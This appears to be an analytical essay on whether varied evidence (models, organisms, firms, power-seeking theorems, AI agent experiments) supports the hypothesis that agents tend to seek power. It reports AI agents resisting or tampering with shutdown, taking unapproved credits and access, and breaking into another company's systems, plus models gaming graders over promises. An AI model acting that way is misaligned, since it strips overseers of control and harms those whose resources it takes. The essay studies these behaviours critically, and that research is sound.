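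Kuorikoski and colleagues argued that a modeller has no reason to expect two different tractability assumptions to cause the same error. The models' results should therefore be roughly independent, given that the conclusion they share is correct, and their agreement should support that conclusion much as agreement between instruments does.

Harris shows that models with a common core can't be independent in this way. If we know someone's weight, one bathroom scale's reading doesn't help us predict another's. But suppose we know that fishing helps the prey, without knowing why. If one model with coupled populations gives this result, we should be more confident that another will too.

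Harris also tries taking as known that the coupling causes the result. This is more promising, but most models also share some tractability assumptions. Even if two models share none, their formulas for how fast predators catch prey may be rivals. If the model with one formula gives the right result, that suggests this formula is the realistic one and the model with the rival formula will fail.

The objection that models share a core is a good one against the argument from independence, but it doesn't show that agreement between them is worthless. Two newspapers that share a printing works can be as informative as two independent ones. A shared core undermines the models' agreement most if the core is wrong.

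Corey Dethier argued in 2024 that models and experiments confirm in exactly the same way, since the theory of confirmation does not distinguish between sources of evidence. This seems right about the calculation, which requires only how likely a model is to give a certain result if the hypothesis is true and how likely if it is false. If a weather model has correctly forecast thousands of days, its forecast can be evidence of rain, just as a barometer reading can. But most theoretical models have no such record, so nobody has a good estimate of either probability.

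Also in 2024, Lorenzo Casini and Jürgen Landes applied work on varied experimental evidence to models. They argue that robustness can confirm even when the auxiliary assumptions stay the same. Lehtinen disagrees, arguing that repeating an experiment can show whether an instrument is reliable, but deriving a result twice from the same assumptions adds nothing. Lehtinen is surely right, except that a second derivation can catch mistakes in the algebra.

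Harris (2025) raises a different problem in *Robustness Reexamined*. Molecules hitting the particles would explain why Brown saw both pollen and glass dust move. But a fact about fish can't by itself explain why several sets of equations agree, because fish have no effect on equations. We would have to add that the models are adequate for answering the question, and not just by luck.

Harris uses this to argue that Schupbach's conditions, which require new evidence to exclude a rival explanation, don't apply to models with incompatible assumptions. If the difference between two such models matters, at most one of them can be adequate except by luck. If it doesn't, they were bound to agree, so the second couldn't have excluded anything. Harris thinks someone who doesn't know whether the difference matters faces the same problem. That last step seems mistaken, because the ecologist didn't know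 whether hiding places mattered and learned something by finding out.

Harris does accept that agreement can be evidence even if only one source is right for the right reason. In a variation on one of Harris's examples, a detective has four equally likely suspects and three people to question. Exactly one of the three saw the murder, and the others will guess at random. If the first person names the butcher, the probability that the butcher did it rises from 25% to 50%. If the second agrees, it rises to 75%, and if the third does too, the butcher's guilt is certain. This reasoning works only because the detective knows that one of the three is a witness, whereas modellers rarely know that one of their models is right.

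### Finding out which assumptions matter

Lehtinen now bases the case for robustness on two rules about logical learning. Under the confirmation rule, deriving a result from a new set of assumptions that includes X should make us more confident that the result needs X. Under the disconfirmation rule, deriving the result without X should make us less confident. When the ecologist adds hiding places and still derives the result, we should become more confident that it needs the coupling and less confident that it needs the assumption that prey can't hide.

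We gain almost nothing by changing something that obviously doesn't matter, such as the colour of the fish. The disconfirmation rule also prevents a silly use of the confirmation rule. We could add "the moon is made of green cheese" to Volterra's assumptions and still derive the result, but the claim about the moon gains no support because we can derive the result without it.

An assumption that a model doesn't need may still describe an important cause in the world. Thomas Schelling showed with a checkerboard model that mild preferences for similar neighbours are enough to produce segregated cities. Lehtinen points out that this doesn't rule out racist city planning as a cause of segregation in real cities, because either cause might be enough on its own.

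Models can also let data about one thing support a prediction about another. Suppose several coupled models fit the wartime catches and predict that a new pesticide will increase the number of pests. If both results survive changes in the auxiliary assumptions, both probably depend on the coupling, so the catches become better evidence for the prediction about pests. Lehtinen's main example is climate models, in which past and future warming depend on the same core.

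If someone derived the wartime result without the coupling, the catches would no longer support the prediction about pests in this way. Lehtinen accepts that the support may never be very strong, and that the result could still depend on a false assumption common to all the models.

### A robot that keeps its options open

The best-known theorem about power-seeking comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent in a Markov decision process, a set of states that each have a reward. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. An optimal agent chooses the actions that bring it the most reward over time.

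Imagine a robot in a corridor. Going left switches it off for good. Going right leads to a hall, from which it can enter the kitchen or the library and stay there. The robot's only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run, so all that matters is where it ends up.

Suppose the rewards for being off, in the kitchen and in the library are 10, 5 and 0, in some order. In two of the six possible orders, being off has the highest reward and the robot should go left. In the other four, it should go right. The same is true of any three different rewards, and if there were 99 rooms on the right, the robot should go right in 99% of the orders.

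Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, where "most" refers to a count of the ways to rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states. If one action leads to a copy of everything that another leads to, and perhaps more, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. They prove this for a large class of environments, including many in which someone can shut the agent down.

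Power here means, roughly, the best average reward an agent could get from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a robot that is off can expect an average reward of 1/2. A robot in the hall can expect 2/3, because it can pick the better of two rooms. Going right therefore increases the robot's power.

The theorem is a reply to critics who think that people worry about power-seeking AI only because they imagine it with human instincts, since it does not assume that an agent wants to survive. But it covers only agents that choose perfectly and can see their exact state. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

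### Later theorems

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. It requires only that the agent be "retargetable", meaning roughly that rearranging the agent's settings can switch its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger.

In one of their examples, Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, and only the ghost kills him. If a number from 1 to 6 controls what he does, and he goes to the ghost only when it is 1, he survives on five of the six settings. The theorem also covers an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random, because it survives two times out of three, but not an agent that goes to the ghost whatever its settings are.

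So this theorem applies even if the agent doesn't want anything. By Lehtinen's rules, that is a reason to think Turner's original result depended less on perfect choice than on counting rearrangements. Thorstad (2026) says in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a 2023 theorem about trained agents, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, also builds on Turner's model.

An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares concerns an agent that lives in a world divided into regions and decides how to spread its resources among them. Particular rules determine how each region changes and how the resources used at one step produce more at the next. In Tarsney's view, these rules are among the specific assumptions that limit what the theorems can support.

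Tarsney's own theorems use decision trees, in which an agent faces a series of choices and chance events before reaching a final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its goals are random in the sense that every rearrangement of the same values among the outcomes is equally likely. Tarsney also assumes that no range of goals is impossible and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

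In Tarsney's simplest sense, an agent has more power if it has all the possibilities it would otherwise have and some extra ones. Suppose one branch offers a choice of an apple or a pear, and another offers an apple, a pear or a plum. An agent that likes plums best takes the second branch. Any other agent is equally happy with either branch and picks one at random. Two thirds of agents with random preferences therefore take the second branch. Tarsney proves in general that more than half of such agents always take the branch with the extra options.

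Extra power sometimes helps with every goal, as a large sum of money might, and then almost every agent will choose it and even take some risk to get it. When two branches lead to different outcomes, Tarsney compares them by relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. More than half of random agents still choose the branch with more power if that power is greater in a sufficiently strong sense.

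Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the others equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise the chance of any one to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect and one worthless always gets a perfect outcome with the veto, but only 80% of the time with the boost. An agent that finds only one outcome perfect gets it 50% of the time with the veto and 60% with the boost. So we can't say which gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

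The problem is smaller for an agent that could get nearly *absolute* power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. But Tarsney's kind of power doesn't always come at other people's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever the others suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings.

These theorems share several assumptions. Except in Turner and Tadepalli's version, the agent reliably maximises either reward or expected utility. It values states or outcomes and has no objection to seeking power as such. Turner and Tadepalli warn that the rewards used to train an agent may not describe what it ends up wanting. Most importantly, all the theorems except Benson-Tilsen and Soares's treat rearranged versions of a goal alike.

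### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad argues that Turner's theorem doesn't support the claim that matters for catastrophic risk, that AI agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. An agent might do both to be better able to save the whales.

Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose that going left no longer switches the robot off but sends it to "Dreamland", a network of ten harmless states. It can never leave the network, where it counts sheep in different ways. There are two rooms on the right, so a Dreamland state is best in 10 out of 12 rearrangements. By the theorem's reasoning, most robots should now go left.

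If agents really would, we have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, presumably because the different ways of counting sheep are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the second answer, and notes that it also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. The person values helping at 1 and the crimes at −100, −150 and −500. In three quarters of the possible rearrangements, a crime has the highest value, but this doesn't make the person likely to commit one, or even lucky not to. A capable AI agent with reasonable training might similarly have good values for a reason rather than by luck.

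Tarsney gives the best reply, which responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney uses random goals to represent our ignorance of what an agent wants, and doesn't claim that developers choose goals at random. If agents with most goals would seek power, then before releasing an agent, developers can't be very confident that training has removed this tendency. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

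Tarsney's simplest result also avoids the Dreamland objection, because it doesn't depend on counting different outcomes. If a robot can stay in the corridor without losing anything and enter Dreamland later, it keeps every option it would have by going in now, and has some others. An agent that maximises expected utility can't do worse by waiting, whatever it wants. But in real choices between more power and less, choosing more usually means giving something up, and then what the agent does depends on its goals.

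Turner and colleagues partly anticipated the point about rearranged values. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though this may be hard to get right. The theorems therefore show what to expect if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. Tarsney agrees that they don't show whether real agents' goals will be anything like random.

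### One line of evidence or several

The theorems of Turner and colleagues, Turner and Tadepalli, and Krakovna and Kramár should count as a single line of evidence, since they share a model. Tarsney's results on relabelled outcomes mostly belong to it too. They show that the conclusion doesn't depend on Markov decision processes or rewards that add up over time, but they keep the symmetry between goals that Thorstad objects to. His objection doesn't apply to Tarsney's result about extra options, but that result covers few real choices. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem is more independent, but its assumptions about the world are more specific.

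The theorems also have little evidence like the wartime catches, where someone has checked a result that depends on the same core. Turner and colleagues mention that in Atari games, staying alive is useful both for finishing the game and for satisfying curiosity. That fits the theorem, but anyone who has played such a game could have predicted it without the theorem.

More theorems of the same kind would therefore add little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that counting rearranged goals is a fair guide to the goals of real AI agents. They think an advanced agent is 80% likely to seek power if the counting is a fair guide and 40% likely if it isn't, which makes 52% overall. Even if new theorems raised the 80% to 100%, the overall figure would rise only to 58%. If evidence about the goals of real agents raised the 30% to 60% instead, the overall figure would rise to 64%.

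## Whether evidence of power-seeking from organisms, firms, theorems and AI agents adds up

People who expect AI agents to seek power rarely rely on theorems alone. They point out that animals, firms and some AI agents already behave as the theorems would lead us to expect. We can set out this argument from convergence in four premises:

1. The evidence from organisms, firms, theorems and AI agents bears on one hypothesis, that agents with very different goals tend to seek power.
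2. Each item is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
3. The items don't share a source that could have produced them all even if the hypothesis were false.
4. Different items exclude different rival explanations.

If all this is right, the four items together should support the hypothesis a good deal more than the best of them does alone.

### Three claims about power

"Agents tend to seek power" can mean several things. Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence, and adds a third that the argument for catastrophic risk needs:

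- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and Thorstad doesn't think this is only because they expect to fail.

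The four items use different measures of power, and they don't all bear on the same claim.

| Evidence | What counts as power | Claim it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Food, territory, staying alive | Agents pursue power |
| Firms | Capital, staying in business | Agents pursue power |
| Theorems | Options, or the reward available across many possible goals | Power would help |
| AI agents | Avoiding shutdown, access nobody gave them | Agents pursue power |

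The theorems bear on the second claim too, but only for idealised agents that do whatever helps them achieve their goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this sort of gap "premise shifting" and cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. If we assume little about who designs an agent, Gallow's results support only three convergent goals, which are preserving options, preserving one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance, and don't support controlling other people as a fourth.

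Tarsney replies that survival, resources and options are all forms of power. This gives us a single but very broad hypothesis. Almost any successful animal or company has more of something useful than it needs, so it isn't very surprising when two of them both count as seeking power, and agreement on a yes-or-no question is weak evidence anyway.

None of the four items directly supports the third claim. Suppose someone gives the second claim a probability of 20% and thinks that, if it is true, there is a 10% chance that agents will go to catastrophic lengths. The third claim then has a probability of 2%. If new evidence raises the second claim to 75% but doesn't bear on how far agents will go, the third rises to 7.5%. But evidence from people does bear on this, since most people want some power and few want all of it. If that evidence lowers the 10% to 5%, the third claim ends up at 3.75%.

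Perhaps AI agents will lack the other values that restrain people. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys, then kept collecting keys when it should have been opening chests. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands what people value, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do, since the tests of AI training described earlier gave different results for multiple-choice answers and actions.

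From here on, the hypothesis is the version of the second claim that matters for instrumental convergence, namely that a wide range of intelligent agents, including capable AI agents, tend to pursue power because it helps them get whatever else they want.

### What animals and firms would do anyway

The comparison with animals and firms goes back to one of the first statements of the thesis, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. By drives he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

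In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will resist being turned off because it can't play chess when off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources from others, since nothing in its goal rules out either. Omohundro compares it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

Omohundro uses animals and firms to explain why agents would be rational enough to behave like this. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They will keep driving in a circle, wasting time and fuel without ever being better off. Competitors can exploit this sort of inconsistency to take an agent's money in a market or leave it with fewer descendants in nature. Omohundro concludes that economics and evolution push agents towards rationality. *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a set of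 slides from his website, includes the line "Nothing special about AI here", meaning that the drives apply equally to humans, corporations, animals and political groups.

We would expect most of this behaviour from animals even if the hypothesis were false. Animals that didn't feed themselves or avoid predators left few descendants. Natural selection could therefore make guarding food and territory common among animals even if other kinds of agents had no such tendency.

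The hypothesis is about agents that want very different things, but natural selection has shaped every animal's behaviour for reproduction, and most firms have to make a profit. Studying many species and many firms may therefore give us evidence about only two goals.

A defender could point to animals that give up survival when it stops being useful. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn once and die. This makes sense if survival is a means to reproduction, but would be odd if all animals valued survival for its own sake. However, natural selection explains the salmon without any general thesis about agents.

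Evidence from animals also may not carry over well to AI. *The Selfish Machine* discusses an argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire instincts for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources. The paper objects that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. AI development is closer to domestication, in which breeders choose the traits they want.

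This is a good objection to Hendrycks's argument, but Omohundro's doesn't depend on AI systems evolving. His chess robot would resist shutdown because of its goal, no matter who gave it that goal. Domestication also doesn't always remove unwanted behaviour, and many pet dogs still guard their food. But dogs inherited this behaviour from wolves, and AI agents have no comparable ancestors, except perhaps the people whose writing they learned from.

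Firms may not be better evidence just because people design them on purpose. A company may try to stay in business only because its staff want to keep their jobs. Kuipers (2012), an AI researcher, calls corporations artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents, but he also says that the natures and interests of corporations and people are closely linked. He thinks the risk of robots taking over the world is very small, so one can accept the comparison without worrying about a robot takeover.

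The animals and firms we notice are the powerful ones, because those that made no effort to survive have mostly disappeared. So these two pieces of evidence may support the hypothesis a little, but their likelihood ratios can't be far above 1.

### An experiment with ten AI models

Researchers can test AI agents directly and change one thing at a time, but many of the tests use a stand-in for power-seeking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes two such tests. In one, models solving maths problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut them down. In the other, agents losing to a strong chess program occasionally edited the board, especially after being told that they couldn't win by normal play.

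Such results are hard to interpret because later analysis suggested that much of the resistance to shutdown came from unclear instructions. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko therefore designed seven more ordinary tasks with clear official procedures for *Instrumental Choices* (2026). In one, a cloud service is about to run out of credits. The agent is supposed to scale the service down and ask for an extension, but it can also use a tool to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to finish some analyses before its computer is switched off, but it could tamper with the shutdown controls.

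Each task had eight versions. Ten models from several developers attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The researchers mostly used programs that checked the files and accounts afterwards to see whether an agent had taken the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on how the agent described its reasons.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
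| Standard: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, with vague rules | 14 |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Same, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The most informative comparison is between the two versions that permitted it, where agents took it 17 times when it was useful and once when it was useless. If they had been acting out of curiosity, or hadn't understood what the tool did, its usefulness should have made little difference.

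The blocked version also suggests that agents used the shortcut as a means of finishing the task. They took it far more often when they couldn't finish without it, but telling them that the task was critical had no effect. The researchers and an AI model reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent was using the shortcut to get the task done. In 74 of those it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the relevant rules.

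So the experiment is decent evidence that some agents break rules for instrumental reasons. It is weaker evidence that these reasons are *convergent*, meaning that they lead agents with different final goals to use the same means. As far as we can tell, the agents all had the same kind of goal, which was to finish the task at hand. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also make this point, and add that some of the shortcuts in the experiment aren't standard examples of power-seeking.

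The results also varied widely between models. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the official way to fix the credit shortfall was blocked, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In an earlier set of shutdown tests, xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown the most. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) discusses those tests and argues from the differences between companies' models that the behaviour comes from particular training choices.

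That inference seems reasonable, but it leaves open whether training might have added the tendency to the Gemini models or removed it from the others. Whatever its cause, the behaviour was often easy to discourage. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, the researchers repeated the blocked version of the three tasks with the most cases, and the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and giving the agents an approved way to report the problem worked equally well.

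### Agents that want a good score

In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This may not be much stronger evidence of power-seeking than a few borrowed credits. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. It also found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which resembles the blocked version of the experiment.

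This suggests a rival explanation. Developers train agents by reinforcing whatever an automatic grader scores highly. An agent might learn from this to do whatever it thinks will score well. It would then take another team's credits, or another company's data, because it expected a better score.

Reward-seeking is hard to test for, because an agent that aims for a high score and an agent that aims to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that didn't include safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's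 leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding tasks, where the documents concerned trivial choices such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. How often they followed users over developers changed much less.

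This explanation, if correct, would only partly count against the hypothesis. An agent that wants a high score for its own sake and takes control of other people's computers to get one is pursuing power as a means, just like Omohundro's chess robot. Højmark and colleagues also point out that an agent might seek a grader's approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Good scores would then be a form of power. Their method can't distinguish this kind of agent from one that wants the score for its own sake.

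But if wanting a good score explains the behaviour of agents from many developers, those agents share one final goal, and observing even a hundred of them provides little evidence about agents that want other things. The same problem arose with animals and reproduction.

The agents also might not be thinking about a grader at all. Training may have rewarded them for getting past obstacles, and they formed a habit of it. The experiment with seven tasks can't exclude this, because a blocked route is an obstacle and a useless shortcut doesn't get past one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their test doesn't show whether a model is pursuing a reward it learned in training.

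### How the items might share a source

An obvious candidate for a shared source is the habit of treating everything as an optimiser. Omohundro models robots, animals and firms alike as agents that act as if they were maximising expected utility, and most of the theorems use a similar model. Thorstad notes that many arguments from "power would help" to "agents will pursue it" assume that artificial agents optimise goals. Tarsney assumes this in his proofs, but he doubts that enough competition or training must turn any agent into a maximiser of expected utility. If the model describes real agents badly, three of the four items could become much weaker evidence at once.

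The reply is that only the explanation of the observations depends on the optimiser model, not the observations themselves. Squirrels store nuts however we model them, and our model doesn't affect whether the credits in the cloud service moved.

The theory of power-seeking affects which observations people look for. It predicts that agents will resist shutdown, so researchers test whether they do. Someone who looked equally hard for agents that follow procedures and leave extra resources alone would find many. In the experiment with ten models, agents successfully used the official route in 96% of the runs where it was open.

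The other shared source is people. We can draw some of the links like this:

natural selection → people → firms

people → written text → AI agents

Firms and AI agents might therefore resemble each other because both inherit traits from people. Shared training text may also make models from different companies misbehave in similar ways.

These paths don't go through the hypothesis, so they make the items less independent. But knowing how people behave blocks the path between firms and AI agents. A firm then provides new evidence only where it behaves differently from the people in it, and an AI agent only where its behavior differs from the behavior described in its training text.

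### A separate explanation for each group

The four items do better when we ask which rivals they exclude. The table leaves out the theorems, which aren't observations of behaviour.

| Rival explanation | Organisms | Firms | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited instinct | Explains them | Only through people | Only through human text |
| Human ambition | Doesn't explain them | Explains them | Only through human text |
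| Training to satisfy graders | Doesn't explain them | Doesn't explain them | Explains them |

No rival in the table directly explains all three groups. On Schupbach's account, varied evidence is valuable because it rules out rival explanations in this way. For example, someone who thought that only human ambition leads to power-seeking should change their mind after seeing two robins fight over territory.

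The sceptic doesn't have to choose one row. Perhaps animals seek power because of natural selection, firms because people run them, and AI agents because of how developers train them. These causes would together explain all the evidence. As with Myrvold's diseases, several causes that are each common can be a better explanation than a single rare one, even if they look less elegant. We already know that natural selection happened, that people run firms and that graders score AI agents.

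Suppose the sceptic thinks that, even if the hypothesis is false, these causes were 95% likely to produce power-seeking animals, 95% likely to produce power-seeking firms, and 80% likely to produce the results with AI agents. If the three observations are independent given that the hypothesis is false, the probability of getting all three was about 72%. Their combined likelihood ratio is then at most 1/0.72, or about 1.4, which would raise a probability of 20% to no more than about 26%.

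The best reply is that the separate explanations and the hypothesis can both be true. Natural selection favours animals that gather food *because* food is useful, and training reinforces agents that get extra access *because* access helps them finish tasks. On this view, the usefulness of power explains why three different processes had similar results.

That reply works for the claim that power would help with many goals. It works less well for the claim that agents will pursue power, because it implies that whether they do depends on the process that shapes them. Natural selection never rewards an animal for leaving food alone out of respect for the rules, but developers can reward an AI agent for following rules when breaking them would gain it something. The two models that never took a shortcut suggest that such training sometimes works.

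### Combining the four items

We can now see how much the disagreement about independence matters. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 20% for the hypothesis and gives the items these likelihood ratios, which are invented:

- Organisms: 1.5
- Firms: 1.3
- Theorems: 2
- AI agents: 3

The starting odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the items are conditionally independent, we can multiply all the ratios:

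0.25 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 2 × 3 = 2.9

Odds of 2.9 are a probability of 75%. The table shows what happens if some items add nothing to the others.

| Assumption | Combined ratio | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| All four items are independent | 11.7 | 75% |
| Firms add nothing once we know about organisms | 9 | 69% |
| The theorems add nothing | 5.85 | 59% |
| The AI agents screen off everything else | 3 | 43% |

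The person in this example could therefore think the hypothesis is probably true or probably false without changing their view of any single item. The sceptic, who also thinks each group would have behaved much the same way anyway, stays at about 26%.

Evidence from organisms, firms and theorems could still add something to the strongest item, evidence from current AI agents, because people mainly worry about agents that are more capable than today's and face different choices. Current agents can't settle how those will behave. If the hypothesis were only about current agents, the strongest item might screen off the rest, since someone who had watched a particular model do thousands of tasks would have no reason to study organisms as well.

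The theorems should probably get some weight too, since they aren't limited to today's agents. But a ratio of 2 seems high for someone who shares Thorstad's doubts about counting possible goals.

The starting figure should be the probability before taking any of the four items into account, but hardly anyone has formed an opinion about agents without knowing that animals compete for food. If the 20% already reflects what we know about animals, we have to leave out the animal evidence's ratio of 1.5, and the first row falls from 75% to 66%.

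### Is it a consilience?

One possible objection to this way of counting is that the agreement is impressive because the four items are so different in kind. Whewell had this sort of case in mind. He required that the theory come first, that the second class of facts differ in kind from the first, and that the theory explain the second class without adjustment.

Organisms and firms don't meet the first condition, at least for Omohundro's version of the theory. He had both in mind when he framed it, so they can't count as a new class of facts that it explains.

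AI agents are a much better candidate for independent confirmation. In 2008, Omohundro said that AI systems would resist being turned off, and some later did. No one could have tested at the time whether a language model would tamper with its own shutdown controls. This is a success for the theory, and it would be unfair to dismiss it just because we can now think of other explanations.

Still, the evidence for power-seeking differs from Newton's success with the precession of the equinoxes. Newton's theory had no effect on the Earth's axis, but Omohundro's talk has been on the internet since 2009, along with many discussions of the same idea, and language models learn from such text. The theory may therefore have helped produce the facts that seem to confirm it. The classes of evidence are also more alike than planets and the Earth's axis. Even without a theory of agents, someone who knew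 how people behave could have guessed that a machine trained on human writing would sometimes bend the rules to finish a job.

The phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" is a problem for the last condition. The theory fits an agent that takes the shortcut, but it can also fit one that doesn't, because training may have counteracted the drive. The qualification is legitimate only if we can find out separately whether training did so. Otherwise the theory would fit any result, including the 95% of runs in which the agents took no shortcut.

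The four items also have no shared quantity like the mass of the Earth, which Newton's theory let people calculate from both the fall of an apple and the orbit of the Moon. We can't use a number measured in firms to predict how often an AI agent will resist shutdown. So the evidence from AI agents has some features of a consilience, but the four items together don't amount to one.

### Observations that would add a separate line

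More examples of the same kinds wouldn't help much, because the sceptic already expects animals to compete, firms to grow and agents to chase good scores. A new line of evidence would have to come from cases where these local explanations and the hypothesis predict different things.

One could remove discussion of AI and as many stories about ambition as possible from the training text, then give the trained agents a wide range of final goals, including some that extra resources wouldn't help with. If the agents gathered resources only for the goals that resources help with, neither imitation nor a general habit of getting past obstacles would explain this well.

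Højmark and colleagues' method could distinguish the hypothesis from the grader explanation. Researchers could train one copy of an agent on documents saying that graders reward finishing tasks by any means, and another on documents saying that graders penalise any use of unapproved access. If both copies still took unapproved access when it served some goal of their own, a desire for good scores would not explain the behaviour. If only the first copy did, this would support the grader explanation, though an agent seeking approval for strategic reasons might behave the same way.

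For firms, the useful cases are organisations whose founders told them to close, such as a charity that must spend all its money within twenty years. If such charities kept finding reasons to continue, even when their staff had good jobs waiting elsewhere, it would be harder to explain this by the ambitions of the people in them.

The claim about catastrophe needs evidence about how far agents go in seeking power. Agents in the experiment almost never took a permitted shortcut that didn't help them, which is mildly reassuring. But the tasks were short, and extra credits had no value afterward. A better test would run for months, give agents chances to collect far more than they need, and record whether they stop.

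The most convincing evidence would involve a quantity that could differ from one agent to another. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of needing extra computer time later. If it values the time only as a means, and cares only about the average result, it should give up no more than 30% of what the time would be worth to it when needed. The same calculation could set a limit for a company that keeps spare cash. Agents that hoard from habit, or because they have read about hoarding, would have no particular reason to stop at that limit.
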